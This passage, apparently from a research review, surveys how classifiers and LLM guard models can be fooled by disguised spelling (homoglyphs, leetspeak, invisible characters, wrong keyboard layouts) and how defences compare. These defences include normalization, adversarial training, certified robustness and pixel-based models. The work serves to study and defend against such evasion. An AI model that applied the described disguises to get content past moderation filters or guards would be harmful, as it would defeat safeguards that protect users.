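A language model could in principle decide from context whether "4" means a number or a letter, and it doesn't need a complete table of look-alikes. Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025), in *The Lies Characters Tell*, note that such tables go out of date. In a collection of offensive tweets, they found that new look-alikes appeared every year from 2009 to 2022.

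One trial tested two models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, on repairing tweets that contained homoglyphs. In the direct method, the model decided which characters to replace. In the indirect method, a program first replaced every non-Latin character with a blank, as in "b_nana", and the model filled in the blanks. The prompts included a few examples.

The researchers scored each repair by its similarity to the tweet in normal spelling, with a maximum score of 1. They made one set of 28,746 tweets by inserting disguised words from real posts. A second set contained 700 real disguised tweets, and for these the researchers used people's corrections as the normal spelling.

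| Repair | Constructed tweets | Real tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| NFKD (NFKC without recombining) | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Cyrillic transliteration | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini, indirect | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Unicode normalization again didn't help. Transliteration helped somewhat, but it replaces letters by sound, not shape. Cyrillic "р" looks like "p" but sounds like "r", so "рeach" becomes "reach". Llama beat transliteration on the constructed tweets but not on the real ones.

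The direct method worked better for both models. Filling in blanks throws away the shape of the character, which is the best clue to the intended letter. It also leaves no letters to work from when every character in a word is a look-alike, which was true of 172 of the 2,433 disguised spellings in the researchers' sample.

Cooper and colleagues then gave the 700 real tweets to four hate speech classifiers that they hadn't trained on such text. The error rates below are calculated from the reported accuracy, recall and precision (the share of flagged tweets that were hateful). These figures also imply that about 40% of the tweets were hateful. "Rewritten" means rewritten by GPT-4o-mini using the direct method.

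| Classifier | Hateful missed, disguised | Hateful missed, rewritten | Harmless flagged, disguised | Harmless flagged, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 17% | 43% | 40% |
| 2 | 56% | 16% | 25% | 39% |
| 3 | 73% | 51% | 17% | 16% |
| 4 | 84% | 25% | 11% | 36% |

Rewriting the tweets with GPT-4o-mini sharply reduced the number of harmful ones that classifiers missed. For two classifiers, it also raised the share of harmless tweets flagged, from 25% to 39% and from 11% to 36%. The same two classifiers flagged about 36% and 38% of harmless tweets after people had repaired the spelling, so GPT-4o-mini's mistakes aren't the main cause. Both were already prone to false alarms on this kind of tweet, and the altered spelling had hidden some of the words that triggered them, so normalization brought the false alarms back.

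A weaker rewriter can cause classifiers to miss more hateful tweets than they would with no repair, as happened to three of the four classifiers with Llama's indirect method.

The researchers chose tweets that contained look-alikes, so the method's side effects on other text remain largely unknown. A prompt to replace all non-Latin characters could damage a message that quotes a Russian name in Cyrillic. A model also can't restore disguised text that it doesn't recognize. GPT-4o, for example, mistook a disguised insult on RedNote for an ordinary remark about a building. Running a language model on every message also costs far more than looking up characters in a table. An operator willing to pay for it could ask the same model to judge the message directly, but the experiment didn't compare the two approaches.

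### Normalizing the training data

Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DeBERTa-ConPara* that normalizing a classifier's training examples to match the normalized messages it will receive can remove useful examples. They trained an AI-text detector on about 1.5 million English texts, including part of RAID, which contains the same articles in original and altered versions. Normalization turned many altered versions back into exact copies of the originals, and the researchers' procedure discarded the duplicates. In a sample of 1,892 RAID texts, only 1,223 distinct ones remained, a loss of 35.4%. The detector was therefore trained without any look-alike or invisible characters.

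The researchers compared every combination of normalized and raw text on 672,000 test texts. The table gives the share of machine-written texts detected at a 1% false positive rate.

| Training text | Text at use | Unaltered texts | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized | Raw | 95.3% | 79.5% |
| Normalized | Normalized | 95.4% | 94.5% |
| Raw | Raw | 97.2% | 93.8% |
| Raw | Normalized | 97.0% | 96.6% |

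The detector did worst when its training data was normalized but the incoming text was not. It then caught only 11.1% of machine-written texts with look-alike characters and 1.1% of those with invisible characters. When trained on raw data, it caught 85.8% and 73.8% without normalizing the incoming text, because it had learned from altered examples. Normalizing the incoming text raised both figures to 97.0%, the same as for unaltered text.

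Normalizing incoming text before classification helped in all four of the researchers' comparisons, two of which used a version of the detector that also measured features of writing style. The gains ranged from 1.1 to 15.0 points. The case against normalizing the training data is weaker when the incoming text is normalized as well. In the table, normalizing both lowered the score by only 2.1 points compared with normalizing the incoming text alone, while retraining one version with different random starting values produced results as much as 10.7 points apart. The detector with normalized training data was also trained on fewer texts.

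Almost all the benefit came from two of RAID's twelve categories, look-alike and invisible characters. On two other collections, which contain no such alterations, normalizing the text made almost no difference. This suggests that normalization does little harm to ordinary English, but Mady and colleagues tested no other language, and their program deletes the invisible formatting characters that Persian and Sinhala spelling sometimes requires.

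## Training on altered spelling, and what can be proved

Normalization repairs a message before the classifier receives it. Adversarial training leaves the message alone and changes the classifier, by including altered examples in its training data. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Take messages that already have labels, such as "harmful" or "acceptable".
2. Make altered copies and give each copy the label of its original.
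3. Train the classifier on the originals and the copies together.
4. Test it on new messages, using both the kinds of alteration in the training data and kinds left out of it.

*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024) observes that many studies of language models do only half of step 4. These studies show that, as expected, a model resists the alterations it trained on.

The toy classifier for the forum that forbids bananas shows why the other half matters. It gave "ban" a weight of 2, "ana" a weight of 1 and single characters a weight of 0, and it flagged any word that scored above 2. Suppose that retraining on "b4nana" raises the weight of "4" to 1.5. The classifier now catches "b4nana", which scores 2.5, and "b4n4n4", which scores 4.5 even though it was not in the training data. It still misses "bunanna", which has no 4. It also flags the harmless number "44", which scores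 3. To prevent that mistake, the developer would have to add harmless messages with digits to the training data.

### Random, worst-case and human-written alterations

A developer can get altered copies in three ways. A program can change characters at random, which takes little compute, or search for the changes that most reduce the classifier's accuracy. The developer can also collect spellings that people have actually used.

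The search for misleading alterations has to be fast, because the classifier keeps changing during training and an alteration that misled it earlier may no longer work. *HotFlip* (2017) speeds up the search by using gradients to estimate how much the classifier's error would grow if part of the input changed, so the program can choose a promising change without trying them all. This estimate is harder to make for models such as BERT, because changing one character can change the number of tokens.

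Training on random misspellings gives little protection against a program that searches for misspellings the model gets wrong. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary BERT with a version trained on four additional, randomly misspelled copies of every example. They used six language tasks, none of them moderation. In the test, a program searched for a combination of typing errors that made BERT give a wrong answer. It could make one error in every word but had to keep the first and last letters. Average accuracy fell from 86.2% to 6.6% for ordinary BERT and from 83.1% to 12.2% for the version trained on random errors. Four copies cover only a tiny fraction of the possible misspellings, since even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 allowed versions. Random training does better when the test errors are also random, as they were for the retrained probe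 in David and colleagues' study.

Altered spellings made at random or found by a search may not match the ones people write. *Perturbations in the Wild* used several programs to alter offensive words, then looked for the altered words in real comments. The table gives the share of each program's alterations that appeared there.

| Program | Reddit comments | News comments |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
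| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.3% |
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |

Eger and colleagues used the program VIPER in their reading test. ANTHRO is the researchers' own program and scores well by design, because it draws on more than 600,000 spellings collected from people's writing. A BERT classifier trained on such spellings had 3 to 14% better precision on human-written alterations than Perspective. Perspective is a different classifier with different training, so the altered spellings may not explain the whole difference. *NoisyHate* could provide real altered sentences for a cleaner test.

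Gains also transfer poorly between kinds of alteration. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies from 2020 in which adversarial training worked well against the alterations used in training but less well against others. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) suggests a reason: when a model represents words by their pieces, swapping two letters changes the pieces of every word differently, so there may be no common pattern to learn. The model may also fit the artificial errors so closely that it does worse on normal text. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* reports that training on several kinds of alteration at once can protect better against unseen kinds than training on one.

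### Altering harmful and harmless messages alike

If developers alter only harmful examples, a classifier can learn that odd spelling is a sign of harm. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes an attempt to prevent this in a small guard model for Russian and English, released in September 2026. The guard is a version of Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, and answers only "safe" or "unsafe". Its training set has 464,092 examples and, where possible, pairs a harmful message with a harmless one from the same field, such as drugs and pharmacology.

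The developers added 38,729 altered copies, some harmful and some harmless. They used eight kinds of change: random capitals, inserted symbols, replaced symbols, invisible characters, leetspeak, phonetic respelling, Russian in Latin letters, and Russian typed with the keyboard set to English.

Their main test uses 345 harmful and 450 harmless Russian requests, each altered in eight ways, five of which also appeared in training.

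| Alteration | In training? | Harmless flagged | Harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| All lowercase | No | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| All capitals | No | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Informal rewording | No | 10.7% | 30.7% |
| Random capitals | Yes | 19.3% | 13.6% |
| Inserted symbols | Yes | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| Replaced symbols | Yes | 12.7% | 12.2% |
| Latin letters | Yes | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 26.2% | 12.5% |

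On average across the eight alterations, the guard flagged 13.9% of harmless requests and missed 12.3% of harmful ones. Both rates are much higher than for the same requests in normal spelling, so training on altered harmless messages didn't stop the guard from flagging harmless requests because of their spelling. The training may have reduced these false alarms, but Oblakov and colleagues don't report a version trained with only the harmful examples altered, so the benefit is unknown.

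The three untrained alterations can't show how well the training transfers in general. Lowercase text is easy for almost any model, and informal rewording changes more than spelling. Leetspeak, invisible characters and phonetic respelling appeared in training but not in this test.

A mismatch between the training and test programs during development is more informative about transfer. Someone who types "банан" ("banana") with the keyboard set to English gets ",fyfy". The training program imitated this, but the test program left five letters unchanged, including "б", and so produced "бfyfy". An early build of the guard missed 67.5% of harmful requests altered by the test program. The developers then changed the training program to match the test program and rebalanced the altered examples, and the released guard misses 12.5%. The builds also differed in other ways, but the early one clearly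 had trouble with a slightly different version of an alteration it had been trained on. The original training program was closer to what a keyboard produces, so the 12.5% may not hold for people who really type with the wrong layout.

### Misses traded for false alarms

The build just before the released one missed only 6.1% of harmful requests in the wrong layout, but it flagged 35.8% of harmless ones. Rebalancing the data cut false alarms to 26.2% but doubled the miss rate. The developers then tried six more rounds of added data and a different training objective, and none of them improved both rates on altered text. They used the same small model throughout, and a larger one might have improved both, but size alone doesn't solve the problem. On a subset of the data, a model with 32 billion parameters flagged 82.7% of harmless wrong-layout messages, while the small guard flagged 25.3%.

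The next table compares several guards on the Russian requests. Many of the harmless requests in normal spelling have no altered versions, so the two columns for harmless requests are better for comparing guards than for measuring the effect of spelling.

| Guard | Harmful missed, normal | Harmful missed, altered | Harmless flagged, normal | Harmless flagged, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro (0.6B) | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
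| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 14% | 21% | 7% | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 10% | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed the fewest altered harmful requests and flagged about as many harmless ones as the other guard of its size. Its developers wrote the test and used it to choose between versions, which gave it an advantage. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B missed slightly more harmful requests but flagged far fewer harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 caught more harmful requests after they were altered than before, probably because it is more likely to flag strange text, which would also explain why it flagged a quarter of the altered harmless requests.

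HiveTraceGuard-Pro also raises false alarms on text without odd spelling. Across 19 groups of tests, most of them public, it flagged 26.8% of harmless items and missed 15.6% of harmful ones. On a collection the developers set aside until the guard was finished, it flagged 40 of 71 safe chatbot replies. Those replies continued role-play from attempts to break a chatbot's rules, so they are an unusually hard sample. None of the tests let a writer change the spelling in response to the guard's answers.

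### Overcorrection from a few examples

Training on altered spelling can add far more false alarms when the training set is tiny. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, which had missed many disguised Chinese insults, on 10, 20 or 40 examples from their collection. They also tried two methods that change only the prompt. One added examples of altered toxic sentences with explanations. The other told the model to look for signs of disguise, restore the original wording and then judge it. The first three columns of figures show the share of toxic sentences detected.

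| Version of GPT-4o-mini | Split characters | First letters | Emojis | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.0% | 50.5% | 73.5% | 2.7% |
| Examples in the prompt | 87.1% | 92.5% | 88.4% | 4.0% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 97.3% | 93.6% | 93.9% | 3.2% |
| Fine-tuned on 10 | 98.1% | 98.6% | 95.1% | 30.6% |
| Fine-tuned on 20 | 97.9% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 32.8% |
| Fine-tuned on 40 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 96.7% | 31.3% |

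Fine-tuning on ten examples made detection almost perfect but multiplied false alarms by eleven. If 100 of 10,000 messages were toxic and disguised with split characters, the original model would catch 59 of them and wrongly flag about 268 harmless messages. The fine-tuned model would catch 98 and wrongly flag about 3,030.

The harmless sentences in this test had not been altered, so the model had become more likely to flag any sentence, not just oddly spelled ones. The collection includes no altered harmless sentences, so it couldn't teach the model to tell a disguised insult from a harmless respelling. Native speakers also checked whether the model understood the disguised text. They found that the fine-tuned model's misinterpretation rates were 74% for split characters, 63% for first letters and 43% for emojis. The step-by-step prompt reduced these rates to 48%, 39% and 13%.

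In this experiment, a developer who measured only detection would have chosen the worst version. The prompts did nearly as well on disguised insults with few extra false alarms, although the step-by-step prompt makes the model write a longer answer for every message. The experiment covers one model and at most 40 examples, so it doesn't show that adversarial training always causes overcorrection.

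### Giving a word and its typos the same code

A classifier may pass every test and still fail on an alteration that nobody has tried. Jones and colleagues address this by converting many alterations to the same text before classification. Their program sorts 100,000 common English words into clusters of words that typos could confuse with one another. It replaces each word with the most common member of its cluster, and treats a typo as the most common word it could have come from. If every allowed typo in a sentence leads to the same replacements, none of those typos can change the classifier's answer.

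This protection loses some of the meaning. One letter separates "bread" from "broad", so the program must put them in the same cluster to be safe against every typo, and the classifier can then no longer tell them apart. Jones and colleagues call protection against typos stability and preservation of meaning fidelity. Putting all words into one cluster would give perfect stability but leave nothing to classify. Jones and colleagues tested one version that maximizes stability and another that is slightly less stable but separates some common words.

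Most sentences have only a few possible encoded versions, so a computer can check them all and calculate the exact accuracy under the worst allowed typos. The table gives averages over the same six tasks.

| Step before BERT | Normal text | Typos found by a search | Worst allowed typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | Not calculable |
| Encoding, stability only | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
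| Encoding, balanced | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The corrector, the neutral version from Pruthi and colleagues, did well when a program could change one word but much worse when every word could contain an error. The balanced encoding lost less than 5 points even in the worst case, but it scored 10.1 points lower than ordinary BERT on normal text, which is most of what a platform receives.

The guarantee covers one typing error per word, made with ordinary letters and not at the beginning or end of the word, so it doesn't cover "b4nana" or homoglyphs. The program also puts a blank in place of any string it can't connect to a known word, so it can lose new insults, as the neutral corrector can.

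### A guarantee from random deletion

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) proves a guarantee that covers any character, including digits and homoglyphs. The system makes many copies of a text and deletes each character of each copy with probability p. A classifier labels the shortened copies, and the system returns the most common label. The **Levenshtein distance** between two texts is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character.

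A few edits can change the vote only by a limited amount. To see why, compare a message with a version that has r edits:

1. Line up the two texts so that the unchanged characters form pairs.
2. For each pair, toss one biased coin that says "delete" with probability p, and delete both characters or neither.
3. Toss one such coin for each edit as well. For a replacement, it decides the fate of both the old and the new character. For an insertion or deletion, it decides the fate of the one character involved.
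4. If the coins for all r edits say "delete", no trace of the edits remains. The two shortened copies are identical, so the classifier gives them the same label. This happens with probability p × p × … × p, or pʳ.

In each text taken alone, every character still disappears independently with probability p, so the coins reproduce the real procedure. The two labels can differ only when at least one edit survives, which gives the bound:

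change in a label's share of the vote ≤ 1 − pʳ

With two labels, the winning label stays the same as long as more than half of the copies still receive it. Suppose p = 0.9 and 95% of the copies of a message receive the label "harmful".

- After 5 edits, the share can fall by at most 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.410, which leaves at least **0.540**.
- After 6 edits, it can fall by at most 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.469, which leaves at least **0.481**.

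The verdict therefore cannot be changed by any 5 edits, wherever they are made and whether or not the developer anticipated them. The guarantee does not cover 6 edits, although the verdict may well stay the same.

The drawback is that the classifier must classify text with nine in ten characters deleted. A 200-character message shrinks to about 20 scattered characters, and all six letters of "banana" remain in only one copy in a million. The next table shows how the guarantee depends on p when the vote is 95%.

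| Probability of deletion | Edits covered | Characters left out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 59 | 2 |

The lower rows are unrealistic for short messages, because a classifier could hardly reach a 95% vote from two characters. Even a unanimous vote would extend the guarantee only from 5 edits to 6 at p = 0.9.

### Certificates for files and articles

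A certificate is a proof that no change within a certain distance, called its radius, can alter a particular verdict. A certified verdict may still be wrong, so certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test items whose verdict is both correct and certified to at least that radius.

Huang and colleagues tested random deletion with a classifier that labels computer files as malicious or benign. With 99.5% of bytes deleted, accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for an ordinary classifier. The median certified radius was 137 bytes, and certified accuracy at 128 bytes was 91%. The classifier can tolerate this much deletion because files are long. A 250,000-byte file would still have about 1,250 bytes left, while a 200-character message would have about one character.

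For text, the same group's CERT-ED deletes whole words and counts edits in words. Its base classifier is RoBERTa, fine-tuned on texts with words missing.

| Texts | Average words | Words deleted | Accuracy, ordinary RoBERTa | Accuracy, CERT-ED | Median radius (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, by topic (AG-News) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
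| Spam email (Spam-assassin) | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

Counting edits in words suits altered spelling well because "B4nana", "bunanna" and a version in Cyrillic look-alikes each count as one replaced word. A radius of 2 therefore covers any respelling of any two words, including kinds not yet invented. Added spaces are an exception, because writing "b a n a n a" splits one word into six and uses six edits.

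The method also helped beyond its guarantee. When the DeepWordBug program searched for damaging letter changes, ordinary RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 43.5% on the news topics and 30.0% on the film reviews, while CERT-ED's fell to 56.9% and 49.9%.

These certificates have a small chance of error because no computer can try every possible pattern of deletions. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 shortened copies to choose each label and 4,000 more to estimate its share of the vote, and each certificate holds with 95% confidence. Classifying 5,000 copies of every message would take a platform a lot of computing. Even HiveTraceGuard-Pro, at a median of 14.3 milliseconds per request, would need more than a minute per message if it processed the copies one at a time.

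### When one word decides

Certificates work best when the evidence is spread over the whole text, as it often is in spam and unreliable news, but a moderation decision often depends on one word. Suppose a cooking forum allows "Your soup was wonderful" and forbids "Your soup was terrible". If a classifier allows the first message with a certificate that covers any one-word change, it must wrongly allow the second too. A classifier that judges both messages correctly therefore can't have such a certificate for either. Huang and colleagues make the same point with "He likes cat" and "He hates cat".

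An operator can reduce this problem by flagging a message when only 20% of its copies receive the label "harmful", since people have a reason to disguise harmful messages as harmless but rarely the reverse. At p = 0.9, a harmful message with a 95% vote would then be safe against 13 edits instead of 5. In the malware test, a similar adjustment raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without lowering accuracy. In moderation, a lower threshold could cause many more false alarms, because a fifth of the votes would be enough to flag a harmless message.

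### Limiting the effect of each edit

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, calculate a certificate without random copies. Their method, LipsLev, starts with the classifier's margin, the difference between its score for the winning label and its score for another one. It then calculates a number G, known as a Lipschitz constant, such that one edit can never change the margin by more than G. The certified radius is

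margin ÷ G, rounded down

For example, with a margin of 3.4 and G = 1, no set of 3 edits can change the verdict. If there are more than two labels, the smallest result counts. The method finds G by calculating the most each layer of the network can magnify a change and multiplying these limits. The researchers also train the network so that G is at most 1.

They compared these certificates with a program that tried every possible single edit, up to 85,686 for one AG-News text. The table uses the version of each classifier with the best certified accuracy at one edit.

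| Texts | Accuracy, no edits | Correct after every single edit | Certified, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |
| Fake news | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

LipsLev certified only some of the texts that were safe, because it calculates each guarantee as if every layer magnified a change as much as possible. It was much faster than trying every edit, taking about a hundredth of a second per AG-News text instead of 29 seconds. The high figures for fake news come from only 50 articles. LipsLev counts edits in characters in all four collections, while CERT-ED counts them in words, so their results can't be compared directly.

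The limit on G also makes the classifier less accurate. On SST-2, the same kind of network scored 86 to 89% with ordinary training, which gave no certificates, and about 63 to 67% with the limit. Always guessing the more common label would score about 56%. Short texts were harder to certify than long ones, which is a problem for chat filters because chat messages are often short.

The networks in this test have a single convolutional layer, which scans short stretches of characters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that the method doesn't yet cover transformers, the type of network used in BERT and current guard models. A tokenizer can turn one changed character into several different tokens, and standard transformers have no finite value of G. Random deletion avoids both problems because it uses only the classifier's outputs.

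### Edits and readability

A certificate is useful to a moderator if its radius includes the alterations that people can read and excludes those that change the meaning. Levenshtein distance is a poor way to separate these two kinds of alteration.

| Original | Altered | Edits | Effect on a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| now | not | 1 | Reverses "The soup is now safe to eat" |
| problem | probelm | 2 | Slows reading a little |
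| problem | rpoblem | 2 | Slows reading much more |
| MATERIAL | M4T3R14L | 4 | Hardly delays recognition |
| MATERIAL | M6T2R76L | 4 | Delays recognition clearly |
| cocoa | сосоа (all Cyrillic) | 5 | Invisible in many fonts |
| banana | b a n a n a | 5 | Still readable |

Edit distance doesn't measure how much a change affects meaning or appearance, since one edit can reverse a warning and five can leave a word looking exactly the same. A certificate for 5 edits would require the same verdict for "safe to eat" and "not safe to eat", which are four edits apart, but it wouldn't cover a message with two spaced-out words, which need ten. Edit distance also ignores where a change falls and what the new character looks like, both of which mattered in the reading experiments.

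Some researchers narrow the range of edits to make it more realistic. Jones and colleagues keep the first and last letters of each word fixed because of reading research such as Rawlinson's. ANTHRO accepts a spelling as a variant of a word only if the two share a pronunciation code and differ by few edits. The code treats "0" as "o" and "@" as "a". *Perturbations in the Wild* uses both criteria to find respellings that probably keep their meaning, but none of the certificates above measures distance this way.

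## Giving the classifier the look, sound or bytes of a word

An alteration rarely destroys everything that identifies a word. Multi-view input gives a classifier several representations of the same text, so it can still recognize a word when an alteration damages only some of them.

| Original | Altered | What changes | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| cocoa | сосоа (all Cyrillic) | Every character, and also the sound if a program pronounces it as Russian ("sosoa") | Appearance |
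| banana | bunanna | Letters and tokens | Sound |
| banana | b a n a n a | Tokens | All the letters, in order |

Each representation also hides some real differences between words. The Russian word "сор" ("litter") looks just like the English "cop", and "flour" sounds like "flower". A classifier that used appearance alone to flag the word "cop" would also flag Russian posts containing "сор".

### Combining the representations

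Suppose a forum forbids any mention of cocoa, and a user writes the word in Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. The classifier computes a score from each representation and flags anything above 0.5. The characters score 0.1, the sound 0.1 and the appearance 0.9.

A developer can combine this evidence in three ways. One is to join the vectors for characters, sound and appearance end to end and let the next layer of the network learn what to do with the longer vector. Another is to weight them. With equal weights, the average score here is 0.37 and the message gets through. If the network has learned to rely on appearance when the characters are strange, with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the score is 0.74 and the classifier flags the message. (Real models usually weight vectors instead of final scores.)

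The developer can also train three separate classifiers and combine their results. A majority vote would miss the disguised "cocoa", because only one of the three recognizes it. Flagging a message when at least one classifier flags it would catch the word, but would also cause more false alarms. If each classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and their mistakes are independent, this rule flags 3.0% of harmless messages, while a majority vote flags 0.03%.

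Disagreement between the representations isn't evidence of harm. The letters in "сор" are all ordinary Russian ones, and only context can show whether the writer meant the Russian word for litter. Wang and colleagues warn against treating unusual characters as a sign of harm, since dialects, mixed scripts and playful typography produce them too.

### Characters as small pictures

Eger and colleagues, whose volunteers could restore heavily altered sentences, tried to give software information about what characters look like. They drew each character as a 24 × 24 grid of gray values and used the resulting 576 numbers as its vector. An ordinary model starts with random character vectors and adjusts them during training. After such training, the nearest neighbors of "e" were mostly unrelated Chinese and other foreign characters, whereas with the picture vectors they were variants such as "ė"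 and "ę".

Eger and colleagues tested the picture vectors on four tasks: converting English spelling to sounds, labeling parts of speech, dividing sentences into phrases, and detecting toxic comments. On their own, the vectors helped a lot with spelling-to-sound conversion but slightly lowered performance on parts of speech and phrases. They suspect that later layers of the language model diluted the visual information.

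The vectors worked much better with adversarial training. When half of all characters were look-alikes, adversarial training alone improved part-of-speech labeling by 12 percentage points, and the combination improved it by about 20. Visual information about characters seems to help mainly when a model has also trained on altered text and learned to use that information.

For toxic comments, a simpler method did at least as well. This method, a form of normalization, replaced every unusual character with the ordinary one that looked most like it. It almost completely undid the easy alterations, which only add a mark to a letter. On the harder, name-based alterations, combining picture vectors with adversarial training beat this method on the other three tasks but not on toxic comments.

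When 10% of characters were altered, the undefended classifier gave 24.1% of toxic comments a lower toxicity score and 3.2% of harmless ones a higher score. These figures count any change in the score, however small, so they aren't error rates.

### Models that read text as pixels

A model can also work entirely from a picture of the text. In *MIXAR*, Hu, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained such a model in eight languages. A program draws the text in a fixed font and cuts the picture into square patches, and the model predicts the next patch. The researchers compared it with two token-based models, one trained on the same texts.

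The researchers replaced letters in English prompts with characters from the Unicode Consortium's look-alike list, choosing only those that looked alike in the fonts they used. With 10% of letters replaced, the pixel models kept 54 to 83% of their normal accuracy, compared with 26 to 56% for the token models.

The advantage was less clear with 20% of letters replaced. On simple questions about short stories, the largest pixel model's accuracy fell from 34.6% to 11.4%, and the better of the two token models fell to 8.0%, each about a third of its original level. The pixel model stayed ahead mainly because it had started ahead, and it had almost four times as many parameters.

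The picture looks nearly the same to a person even when a program replaces every letter it can, but the pixel models' accuracy was close to zero with only half the letters replaced. Hu and colleagues trained the models on a single main font and found that they also failed on text in an unfamiliar font. People can read many fonts and kinds of handwriting. An operator can choose the font for typed messages, but not for the words in a picture that a user uploads.

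In *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*, Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) drew each word as a separate picture for a language model to read. They trained this model and a text model of similar size on the same books and encyclopedia articles, then measured each model's perplexity, or how uncertain it is about the next token. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens.

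| Share of characters replaced | Text model | Pixel model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 269 | 139 |
| 10% | 18,581 | 185 |
| 30% | 63,840 | 311 |
| 50% | 79,457 | 485 |

The difference is very large, but perplexity may exaggerate it. If the text model also has to predict the random replacement characters, it scores badly even when it processes the sentence correctly. Both models were also small and trained for only five hours on one processor. The gap was much narrower on a practical task, film reviews, where accuracy fell by 0.3 for the pixel model and 0.6 for the text model as the noise increased.

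### Reading failures in vision-language models

Many current chatbots use vision-language models, which accept both text and images, so an operator could show them a message as a picture without training a new model. In Wang and colleagues' test of Chinese moderation, this helped with look-alike characters but made split characters harder. The study's annotators preferred look-alikes to split characters in 148 of 200 comparisons and the reverse in 20. The relative difficulty of the two alterations was therefore closer to human preferences when the models received pictures.

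*VISTA-Bench* (2026) found that models generally did worse on questions shown as images than on the same questions in plain text, but they did nearly as well when the font was large or standard. An operator who converts typed messages to pictures can choose such a font, but can't choose the font in pictures that users make themselves.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, tested models on damaged text that people can still read. For Chinese, they took 100 four-character idioms, cut the characters horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and joined halves of different characters. For English, they took 100 eight-letter words such as "hardware" and printed the second half of each in green over the first half in red. Ten people, each reading their native language, identified every idiom and word correctly.

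The next table gives each model's best results on the idioms across three prompts. The similarity score gives partial credit for partly correct idioms.

| Reader | Idioms exactly right | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5.2% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5 | 5.0% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.0% | 11.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 11.1% |
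| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| Two LLaVA models | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Telling the models that each shape combined parts of two characters helped little. GPT-5 had the best result on the English words, at 20%. Some words were much easier than others. More than half of the attempts at "keyboard" succeeded, but no model ever recognized "hardware".

The English test may make the models look worse than they are. Its more detailed prompt described the halves as "diagonally fused", although one was printed on top of the other, and both prompts told the models to answer without thinking. In the Chinese test, people could use their knowledge of a limited set of familiar idioms, but that knowledge would help less with an ordinary message. Still, these problems can't easily explain a gap between 5% and 100%.

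Newer models have a similar weakness. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images, each containing two texts, one in thin outlines and the other in soft shading behind it. In their example, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN". Ten people and six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, tried to read both texts at two image sizes. The models' results below are for a prompt that explained where to find each text.

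| Image size | Text | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 pixels | Outlines | 99.7% | 94.0–99.7% |
| 512 × 512 pixels | Shading | 96.3% | 0.0–1.0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | Outlines | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | Shading | 98.7% | 95.0–100.0% |

Shrinking the image erased the outlines, and the models could then read the shading as well as people could, so they apparently give priority to sharp lines when both are present. A moderation system could therefore check each image at two sizes, another form of multi-view input. This would work for these images, but a developer would have to know about the trick first. The study also used only one style of lettering.

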